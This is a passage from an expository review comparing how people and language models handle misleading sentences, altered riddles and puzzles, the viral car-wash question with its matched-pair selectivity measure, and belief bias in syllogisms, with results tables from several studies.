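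A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly each time would get at least one right answer in 30 independent tries about 45% of the time. The evidence was stronger for the typical question that Kim and colleagues labelled a semantic illusion. A Gemma model answered the median question correctly on 17% of the paraphrases, or about five out of 30, and a Llama model on 13%, or about four. The test can therefore identify knowledge that a model has but uses unreliably, though it does not show why the original wording failed, and only some of these errors are likely to be plausibility shortcuts.

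### Garden paths and other illusions

Garden-path sentences combine misleading grammar with a plausible wrong reading. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) varied the two separately. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked whether the man had hunted the deer. One variant replaced the deer with a child, whom a man is much less likely to hunt. Another removed the misleading grammar by reversing the clauses to give "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."

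People correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of questions about what the man hunted. Accuracy was lower when the object was plausible and when the clauses were in garden-path order, and plausibility had the larger effect. Many models showed the same pattern. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%.

These scores probably exaggerate how often readers misunderstood. Amouyal and colleagues marked "yes" as wrong, although they acknowledge that the strictly accurate answer is "not necessarily". If a deer runs into the woods while a man is hunting, he may well be hunting that deer, so even someone who understood the grammar perfectly could reasonably answer "yes". "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" is a better test, because it means the boy washed himself. People did better on sentences of this type.

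A second task gave clearer evidence that models misread the grammar. The models had to split each sentence into two shorter ones. Almost all of them got more than 90% right when the clauses came in the easier order, but they did worse on garden-path sentences. The image generator DALL-E 3 made the same error with the sentence about the barking dog, drawing the boy washing the dog.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, later tested 31 models and a new group of people on a wider range of sentences, covering seven structures. Four of these were garden paths. The others included clauses nested inside clauses and sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people take as advice to treat every head injury, although it literally means that one can ignore them all. People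 averaged 28.3% across the seven structures.

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden paths and 93.7% on the other structures. High effort raised its scores on the four kinds of garden path by 29 to 55 percentage points, and its average over all seven structures from 65.6% to 88.9%. But with more reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 27 points on sentences like the one about the deer.

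The paper conjectures that garden paths are hard for models because the reader has to discard an interpretation, while nested clauses mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of. Some of the smaller models' scores may be misleading because most of the questions have two possible answers, and a model can get about half of those right by guessing. The 11-billion-parameter Llama scored 60.3% on garden paths, so it may have been partly guessing. The 90-billion-parameter Llama scored only 33.3%, well below 50%, which suggests that it consistently preferred the wrong reading, as people do.

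The result was different for the head-injury sentences, where a strong belief about the world favours the wrong answer. People gave the correct, literal answer 28.0% of the time, while GPT-5 at low effort gave it 83.0% of the time.

Earlier models were neither reliably literal nor reliably human-like. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, used the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 assigned to sentences as a measure of acceptability. They tested sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine to most people until they try to say what it means. A model with the same illusion should score such sentences as more acceptable than openly faulty ones. Only BERT and RoBERTa did, and only when the measure covered the whole sentence rather than its key word. No model matched people consistently across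 the three illusions tested.

### Sentences where plausibility should decide

In all these tests, relying on plausibility can lead to a wrong answer. But when the grammar permits two readings, a good reader has to use plausibility to choose between them. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used Turkish sentences similar to "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but a model is more likely than a bodyguard to run from reporters. In other sentences, the more likely choice was the noun in the bodyguard's position.

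The 86 Turkish speakers picked the noun in that position 26.3% of the time when plausibility counted against it and 65.2% when plausibility favoured it, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. For the language models, Karakaş compared the log-probabilities of two short continuations, one for each reading. A small Turkish model showed no shift. A 1.5-billion-parameter model shifted by 10 points in the same direction as the speakers, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 shifted by 20 points in the opposite direction.

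Qwen3 was tested on ten sentences of each kind. It preferred the noun in the bodyguard's position in seven of the ten sentences where that was the more likely reading and in nine of the ten where it was not, so its reversed result depends on two sentences. The difference in the size of its preference, a finer measure, was also in the wrong direction and was statistically significant. Still, the chance wording of a few continuations could have a large effect on such a small set, and Karakaş notes that the study left out the models that are best at Turkish. The results show that these three models made poor use of plausibility when tested this way, a much narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not".

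Cai and colleagues found that ChatGPT was similarly insensitive in English, but to context rather than general knowledge. In "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", either man could have had the rifle. If an earlier sentence has mentioned two poachers, "with a rifle" may identify which one was killed, and people become more likely to read the rifle as the poacher's. ChatGPT chose that reading 6% of the time whether the earlier sentence had mentioned one poacher or two. However, the word "dangerous" may already have identified the right poacher, in which case "with a rifle" wasn't needed to distinguish him.

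### Whether people and models took the same test

In both studies by Amouyal and colleagues, people saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. Each person answered one experimental question after two practice items. The models received the whole sentence and question together, along with worked examples with the correct answers. The scores of 28.3% for people and 88.9% for GPT-5 therefore don't show that the model reads better than a person with the page in front of them.

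Other studies had different mismatches between how they tested people and models. Asami and Sugawara let people see the full sentence but removed it before the question appeared, while BERT received both sentences at once and had trained on many similar problems. In the arithmetic experiment, people typed each sum's answer as they reached it, whereas the models received the entire text before writing anything. Karakaş asked people directly who had run away but never asked the models, and describes the two measures as parallel rather than identical.

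Whether a mismatch between the human and model tests matters depends on the claim. Giving models extra time and access to the text makes it harder to show that they read better than people, but it makes their errors more striking. Bader and Meng attributed people's errors with passives to fragile memory, which is a less convincing explanation for a model that still has the words available when it answers. For the claim that models ignore plausibility, it matters most that people and models get the same explicit question, because a model could be able to identify the likelier reading and still give the other continuation a higher probability because of its wording.

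Human scores also vary widely with the test. Ferreira and Gibson, for example, got different results on passives. The same model can therefore look more or less human-like depending on which human experiment a researcher compares it with. The fairest design would give new participants and models the same text, instructions and examples, and test people both with and without the sentence in view.

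### Short, plain sentences

By 2025, some models could read simple role reversals almost perfectly. o3-mini and o4-mini scored close to 100% on the implausible GELP sentences that Emura and Sugawara kept, even with two extra clauses and sums to solve. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than either, so they should have no trouble with "The dog was bitten by the man."

But those scores exclude one kind of short sentence that models handled poorly. Emura and Sugawara's filter for basic ability removed sentences like "The boy gave the apple the girl" for all seven models. These have the same form as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which people took literally less than half the time in Gibson's experiments. When Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT such sentences in December 2022, it chose the sensible reading 92% of the time. For sentences with an extra "to", such as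 "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", it did so 56% of the time.

The difference between the two forms matches the human pattern, but ChatGPT corrected both more often than people did. A writer who leaves out a "to" would usually want it restored. A model's high score on passives is no evidence of how it will treat a deliberately odd request that looks like a slip.

Comprehension questions also give the model help that it lacks in ordinary use. A question such as "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" directs the model to the relation it should check, whereas a person who gives an unusual instruction seldom follows it with a question about what it meant. GPT-3 improved from 18% to 54% after a warning, which suggests that such help could matter a great deal, at least for an older model. A right answer doesn't show how the model reached it, including whether the model internally represents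 who did what to whom. These questions also don't test whether a model that understands an instruction will follow it.

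## Familiar problems with one detail changed

Riddles and textbook problems often appear in training data alongside their solutions, so a model may be able to answer them by recall. It can't do this for a question about a cocktail blending a bartender, because hardly anyone has written about that. A researcher can test for recall by changing one detail of a familiar problem so that the old solution no longer fits. A model that works from the text should give a new answer, while one that only recognises the problem will give the old one. Unlike a request for a wrong answer, this test doesn't tell the model to depart from its usual answer, so the model has to detect the change itself.

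### Riddles with the trick removed

In a popular riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. His horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so the cowboy leaves the next day. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, and 100 adults each answered three original riddles and three altered ones.

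| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The scoring accepted any answer that made logical sense, so answering that the horse was called Sunday still counted as correct. Even so, all nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of their errors on these involved treating the question as a trick question. People did worse on the real riddles, where 57.6% of their errors came from taking the question literally.

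The human and model scores are not quite comparable. Fascendini and colleagues dropped answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had no old solution to repeat, whereas the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. The question about Moses and the ark suggests that people who know an original can also overlook a change to it.

The researchers tested what the models remembered by giving them the first 40% of each real riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only 3%. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each standard deviation of additional recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on the altered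 version. Starting from the average scores, one standard deviation would raise accuracy on real riddles from about 85% to 89% and lower it on altered versions from about 51% to 44%.

Memorized wording explains the errors only partly, at best. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could reproduce equally many riddles, yet Opus got 34.6% of the altered ones right and Gemini 86.0%, so a model that has memorized a riddle can still answer a changed version correctly. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle, but its accuracy still fell from 73.5% to 50.7%. It may have learned the solutions without the exact words, or it may have learned that questions that sound like riddles usually contain a trick.

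A model has some reason to expect a trick, because someone who describes an ordinary event and then asks "How is this possible?" seems to be posing a puzzle and may have misremembered it. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this expectation could be statistically rational, but reply that the model is still responding to the form of the question and neglecting its content. That description is fair, but it leaves open whether the model missed the changed word or took it for a slip. In the second case, a user could correct the model by saying that the wording is deliberate.

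All nine models ran without extended reasoning and were prompted to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They might do better if they could work through the problem first.

### Conditions that reasoning models rewrote

Written reasoning did not always help in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. One of its puzzles alters the Fibonacci problem, which asks how many rabbits a pair and their offspring will produce. The altered version makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were "temporarily infertile", and calculated the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

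The dataset, ReasoningTrap, has 164 items, of which 84 are mathematics problems and 80 are puzzles based on ten classics. To make the mathematics problems, the researchers had a language model write five variants of each of 220 existing problems. A second model and a human expert then rejected variants that had no valid solution or kept the original answer, leaving 84 of the 1,100.

The researchers wanted to know how often a model failed after it had noticed the altered condition. They had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether the reasoning reflected the condition. The perception-adjusted score counts only the responses that passed:

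perception-adjusted score = P(correct answer | reasoning reflects the condition)

This check serves the same purpose as the base-9 check that Wu, Qiu and colleagues used, but it examines the response that contains the answer. It is not strict, because a model that merely copied the condition into its reasoning might pass.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison, since the same model can run with or without long written reasoning. Its results on the puzzles were:

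| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reflected the condition | 84% | 96% |
| Correct, all responses | 68% | 37% |
| Correct, when the condition was reflected | 74% | 38% |

With long reasoning, the model registered the condition more often but acted on it much less often. Other models' performance dropped less: Claude 3.7 Sonnet's perception-adjusted score on the puzzles fell from 80% to 66% with long reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. On one set of mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o, the conventional model that the researchers grouped it with. Long reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more rigid, and its training probably matters.

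The paper sorts the failures into three types. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps finding new readings of a plain statement. In "input distrust", it assumes the input contains a typo or mistranslation. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more noticeable ones.

Input distrust resembles noisy-channel inference, because the model treats the text as containing an error and answers a corrected version. But a typo is unlikely to turn "temporarily" into "permanently", so a careful reader would take the word as deliberate. The researchers also told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it must follow the instructions. Three versions of this hint raised its perception-adjusted score on altered competition problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%, with an uncertainty of about 7 points on each figure. Distrust of the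 wording could therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

The researchers also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the standard solution and the correct new one, and calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the standard one. Accuracy hardly fell until that share reached about 40%. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share grew as the reasoning went on. A model could apparently consider the familiar method and then drop it, but the longer it pursued the method, the less likely it was to return to the changed condition.

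Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered competition problems from 33% to 54% but lowered its score on the originals from 75% to 31%. To decide whether to set a limit, a user would have to know in advance which kind of problem they had. The items cover only mathematics and puzzles, though other researchers have altered medical cases on the same principle.

### The trip to the car wash

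In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive. The question spread quickly, and sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*.

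Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to many more models for the software company Opper. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models recommended walking, and only five answered correctly every time in repeated trials. In a short survey inside mobile apps, which gave people no incentive to answer carefully, 71.5% correctly chose driving.

Here the familiar problem is whether to drive a short distance, and the detail that changes the answer is the purpose of the trip. Unlike the infertile rabbits, the decisive fact is missing from the text, so the model has to infer it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how much that hidden requirement influences a model's choice. They took seven models with downloadable weights and calculated a score from the log-probabilities of the two answers:

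s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the requirement that the car be at the car wash alone determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, and they expected the line to be flat. If the requirement were only one influence among others, the car-wash line would have the same shape as the coffee line but lie lower.

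The lines had similar shapes in all seven models, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Three of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Driving first wins, coffee | Driving first wins, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

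A score of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B assigned "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". The purpose of the trip had lowered the score, but not nearly enough to change the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered "drive" at every distance. It favored "walk" only weakly even when the trip was for coffee, so a small reduction was enough to change its answer.

The results support the idea that the requirement shifts the choice without deciding it, although the size of the shift varied with distance. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres and averaged 4.9 over all distances. A preference for driving that grows with distance is not in itself an error, because someone whose car wash is 10 kilometres away has two good reasons to drive, the distance and the need to have the car there. The clearer error is that six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres in all six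 phrasings of the question. Li and colleagues scored the answer immediately after the prompt, so these figures describe the models' initial preference, not what they would conclude after writing out their reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 everyday prompts to see how widespread the problem was. In 142 of these, an unstated requirement ruled out a tempting option. The models got 84.2% of those right on average, but only 61.5% when the requirement was that an object be present, like the car at the car wash. They averaged between 82% and 93% on other kinds of requirement, such as needing a service that the nearest shop doesn't offer. GPT-OSS-120B had answered the car-wash question correctly, but it had the lowest overall score and got only 31.7% of the questions about a required object right.

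Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found a similar weakness with 100 new brainteasers in 20 categories. Eight models averaged 40% on one of the two hardest categories, which has questions such as whether to walk or sail to a dock where one's boat needs repairs. Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points but lowered their scores in some categories by as much as 27 points. Each category has only five questions, so one or two questions could account for a drop of that size.

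### Scoring both versions of a question

A model can get full marks on a test made up entirely of trick questions without considering their hidden requirements. For example, a model that has learned that driving is the safer recommendation will correctly tell a user to drive 50 metres to a car wash to get their car washed, but it will also tell a user to drive there to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs. In one version of each pair a requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. One edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the better option. That option had to be different in the two versions. Two auditors also checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate pairs, 100 passed.

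The measure they used is selectivity, or how far a model's choice changes when the fact that should decide it is removed. The cautious option is the one that the requirement calls for, such as driving:

pA = P(cautious option | requirement applies)

pR = P(cautious option | requirement removed)

S = pA − pR

A perfect model always chooses the cautious option when it is needed and never otherwise, so its selectivity is S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that ignores the requirement chooses the cautious option with the same probability q in both versions, so S = q − q = 0. The model that always drives has q = 1, so it scores 100% on the trick questions but has a selectivity of zero.

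Accuracy over both versions is the average of the two success rates, pA and 1 − pR. Subtracting it from accuracy on the trick questions alone shows how much the trick questions flatter a model:

pA − ½[pA + (1 − pR)] = ½[pR − (1 − pA)]

In the last bracket, pR is the rate at which the model acts on a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses a real one. Trick questions overstate a model's ability whenever the first rate is higher than the second.

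Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00, the best of the ten models tested, but its pR was 0.184, so its selectivity was 0.816. Its accuracy over both versions was 90.8%, which was 9.2 points lower than on the trick questions alone, and it dropped from first place to fourth. It usually gave the right answer to both versions in 81 scenarios and usually chose the cautious option both times in the other 19.

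| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied absent requirements more often than the human raters did, in 12% to 39% of trials compared with 10%. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity than the raters, 0.876 against 0.867, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 0.92, so the two were about equal. The raters' selectivity is also somewhat inflated, because their agreement determined which items entered the test.

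Over-application often does little harm. Someone who drives to collect a lamp still gets it home, but someone who walks to collect a couch does not. A cautious adviser who was unsure might reasonably recommend driving in both cases, and the models had to choose one of two options, so they could not say that either would do. But the raters faced the same choice and seldom leaned towards caution when nothing required it.

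The original failure also appeared in the paired test. On scenarios that required an object to be present, the ten models chose the cautious option 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with 92% or more for other requirements. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors on these scenarios.

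### Prompts that seemed to fix the problem

In Jo's tests of the car-wash question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials when given no special instructions. Jo then told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, a method borrowed from job interview preparation, and it correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

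Jo didn't include a question to which walking was the right answer, so the prompt could have made Sonnet 4.5 more attentive or just more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues ran the necessary comparison for similar prompts. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, only DeepSeek R1 with the prompt to break down the goal showed a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04.

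The same instruction can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions, the share of the 500 prompts that it answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, but its selectivity on the matched pairs fell by 0.04. The instruction barely changed its performance on the trick versions and made it choose the cautious option more often when the requirement was absent.

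GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in the larger set, by 10.6 points where a requirement applied and 12.1 points where it had been removed, so we can't conclude that the first improvement was only extra caution. The two tests differ in wording, format and scoring, and Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to any one of these. On the matched pairs, GPT-5.4 already had a pA of 0.92, which left little room for gains on the trick versions.

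A prompt can also seriously harm a model's performance in ways that trick questions don't reveal. In a further test, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy on the trick versions hardly changed, but it answered more often as if the requirement applied when it didn't. This over-application rose by 31 percentage points, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

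Automated grading can introduce the same bias. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 grading notes that described the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where that requirement had been removed. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

A prompt that works in isolation may stop working in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Jo's method got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend driving in 100 of 100 trials. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt typical of commercial applications, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

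### Recalled answers, salient cues and missed inferences

A model that gives the usual answer to an altered problem may be recalling a solution, reacting to a prominent detail or failing to work out what follows from the facts. These causes can combine, but the experiments provide some ways to tell them apart.

The strongest evidence for recall comes from the riddle study, where recall helped models on the original riddle and hurt them on the altered version. Recall does not explain the early car-wash failures well, because the question was new and the models had no published answer to repeat. They had instead learned a general habit of recommending walking for short trips.

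Li and colleagues found more direct evidence that the distance influences models' answers. They wrote 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the same misleading cue, and average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the cue weakened. When they hid or replaced the distance in the car-wash question, every model shifted towards recommending driving. Hiding the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects, though the size of the difference depended on what they put in its place.

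Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested another kind of cue. Their 1,145 items describe tasks that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that suggest a calculation. The more numbers an item contained, the less often models pointed out that the task was impossible. The researchers did not vary the numbers alone, so longer or more complicated stories may explain part of this pattern.

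Jo gave Sonnet 4.5 a user profile that put the car in the driveway at home, but the model still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials, so supplying the car's location was usually not enough. When the model answered wrongly without special instructions, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and it corrected 95% of those answers. The model could therefore make the inference once someone pointed it to the relevant fact, although Jo acknowledges that the question was a strong hint.

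Li and colleagues tested whether models did better when the question stated the requirement, for instance that a couch is too heavy to carry. To control for the extra words, they compared this with adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. Stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, while the irrelevant clause had almost no effect. The models that had missed the most requirements gained the most, which suggests that they had not been inferring the requirements on their own.

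In other cases, a model makes the inference but does not act on it. In about a tenth of the failures in Jo's experiment, the model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. In the study by Wu, Xue and colleagues, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the impossible request on 44% of all items, compared with 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Wu, Xue and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. They took responses in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, then asked about it again. When they revealed the problem or asked about it out of context, the models identified it more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' first responses had already shown that they knew something was wrong. A better test would ask the same questions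 of models that hadn't noticed the problem.

### Results on newer models

Several strong newer models answered the original question correctly in Opper's later tests. Every model chose driving in a test that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and so did Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in another. But in the wider group of 35 models in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 wrongly chose walking, including the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 chose driving. Each model answered only once in these tests.

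New items were still difficult for some strong models of 2026. On the impossible tasks that Wu, Xue and colleagues devised, Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to proceed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.4%. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote their items repeatedly and kept versions that made a strong model fail. They also had no matching set of possible tasks, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

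DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score on the impossible tasks is surprising because it did best of all ten models on the matched pairs. The pairs were short questions with two labelled answers, one of them correct. The impossible tasks were requests for a plan or a calculation, and the model had to reject the request without being offered that option. Skill at choosing between two given actions may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will interrupt a task it has been asked to carry out.

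The car-wash question itself has become a poor test of inference because it has circulated widely since February 2026. Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question" in its reply and correctly explained why the car had to come along, but a model could have learned the explanation together with the answer. Asking about the gift card would now be more informative, because a model that had only learned to recommend driving to the car wash would recommend it for that errand too.

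## Reasoning from premises and rules that contradict common knowledge

In "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers", all three statements are true, but the last doesn't follow from the other two, since mice also need water and aren't flowers. In "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk", the conclusion is false but does follow, because it would have to be true if both premises were. Logicians call such arguments syllogisms, and they call a syllogism valid if its conclusion follows from its premises in this way.

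People told to judge only whether a conclusion follows from the premises tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias. People usually examine an argument to find out whether its conclusion is true, so a syllogism task that tells them to ignore that question tests instruction following as well as logic.

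### Four kinds of argument

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They ran three experiments, with 24, 64 and 32 students, on topics such as smoking and police dogs. The table gives the smoking arguments in simpler words, and the percentage of arguments of each kind that people accepted across all topics:

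| | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
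| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The flaw in the invalid, believable argument is easy to miss. Its premises would also be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, but its conclusion would then be false. In the first experiment, people accepted this kind of argument as often as the valid one with a believable conclusion. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

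In the third experiment, the researchers told participants twice to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage. People still accepted 67% of the invalid, believable arguments. The stricter instruction seems to have made little difference, since the figure was higher in the first experiment but had already fallen to 66% in the second, which used the original wording.

Later attempts to change the instruction had mixed results. In the first experiment of *Debiasing by instruction*, belief bias persisted even though the instructions emphasised logical necessity, a result that conflicted with an earlier study. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues report a strong improvement after a subtle wording change. They attribute much of the difficulty to how the instructions convey what the task requires. If they are right, some people who seem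 unable to set belief aside have misunderstood the question.

In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, 25 people mentioned both premises when they discussed the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them accepted it. Only 5 of the 23 who didn't mention both premises accepted it. Attention to the premises may have helped people resist the bias, although they may also have mentioned the premises to justify an answer they had already chosen.

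Belief could make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it could just make them readier to say "valid". Signal detection theory, a method for separating ability from willingness to say "yes", measures the ability as:

sensitivity = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the third experiment, sensitivity was about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones, so people seemed to reason better when they doubted the conclusion. But Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found no general difference in sensitivity between the two. Belief mainly changed how willing people were to say "valid". It seems to push people towards one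 answer without replacing their logic, much as the purpose of a trip to the car wash shifted models' choices without fully determining them.

### Language models judging syllogisms

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and five models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on new syllogisms. People and models were both more accurate when the logically correct answer matched common belief, and their main error was accepting believable conclusions that did not follow from the premises. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese test of belief bias, suggests that training on human preferences may strengthen the bias, but the two tuned models in the 2022 study offer little support for this.

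False premises alone caused few errors. When Lampinen and colleagues asked people and models to choose an ending for "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", both usually chose the correct one, that seas are smaller than puddles. Beliefs influenced answers more on the study's syllogisms, where the logic was harder.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments. They grouped the arguments by whether logic and belief agreed (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) or conflicted. Accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on average when the two agreed, but this figure is a poor measure of belief bias. Half of the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments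 in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument, whatever its content, would score 78% on the "agree" group and 26% on the "conflict" group.

The paper reports how often each model accepted valid arguments and how often it was right when it accepted one. From these figures one can calculate the gap that would appear if believability made no difference, shown in the last column:

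| Model | Agree | Conflict | Gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −24.6 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking's large apparent belief bias is entirely explained by its general reluctance to accept arguments. Gemma 3's answers leaned about 11 points towards belief after correcting for its tendency to accept too many arguments of every kind. Without that correction, it appears to have the opposite bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no errors and gave the same answer to the meaningful and nonsense versions of an argument 99.2% of the time. Stronger models have appeared since, and the best of them are unlikely to show much belief bias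 on simple syllogisms.

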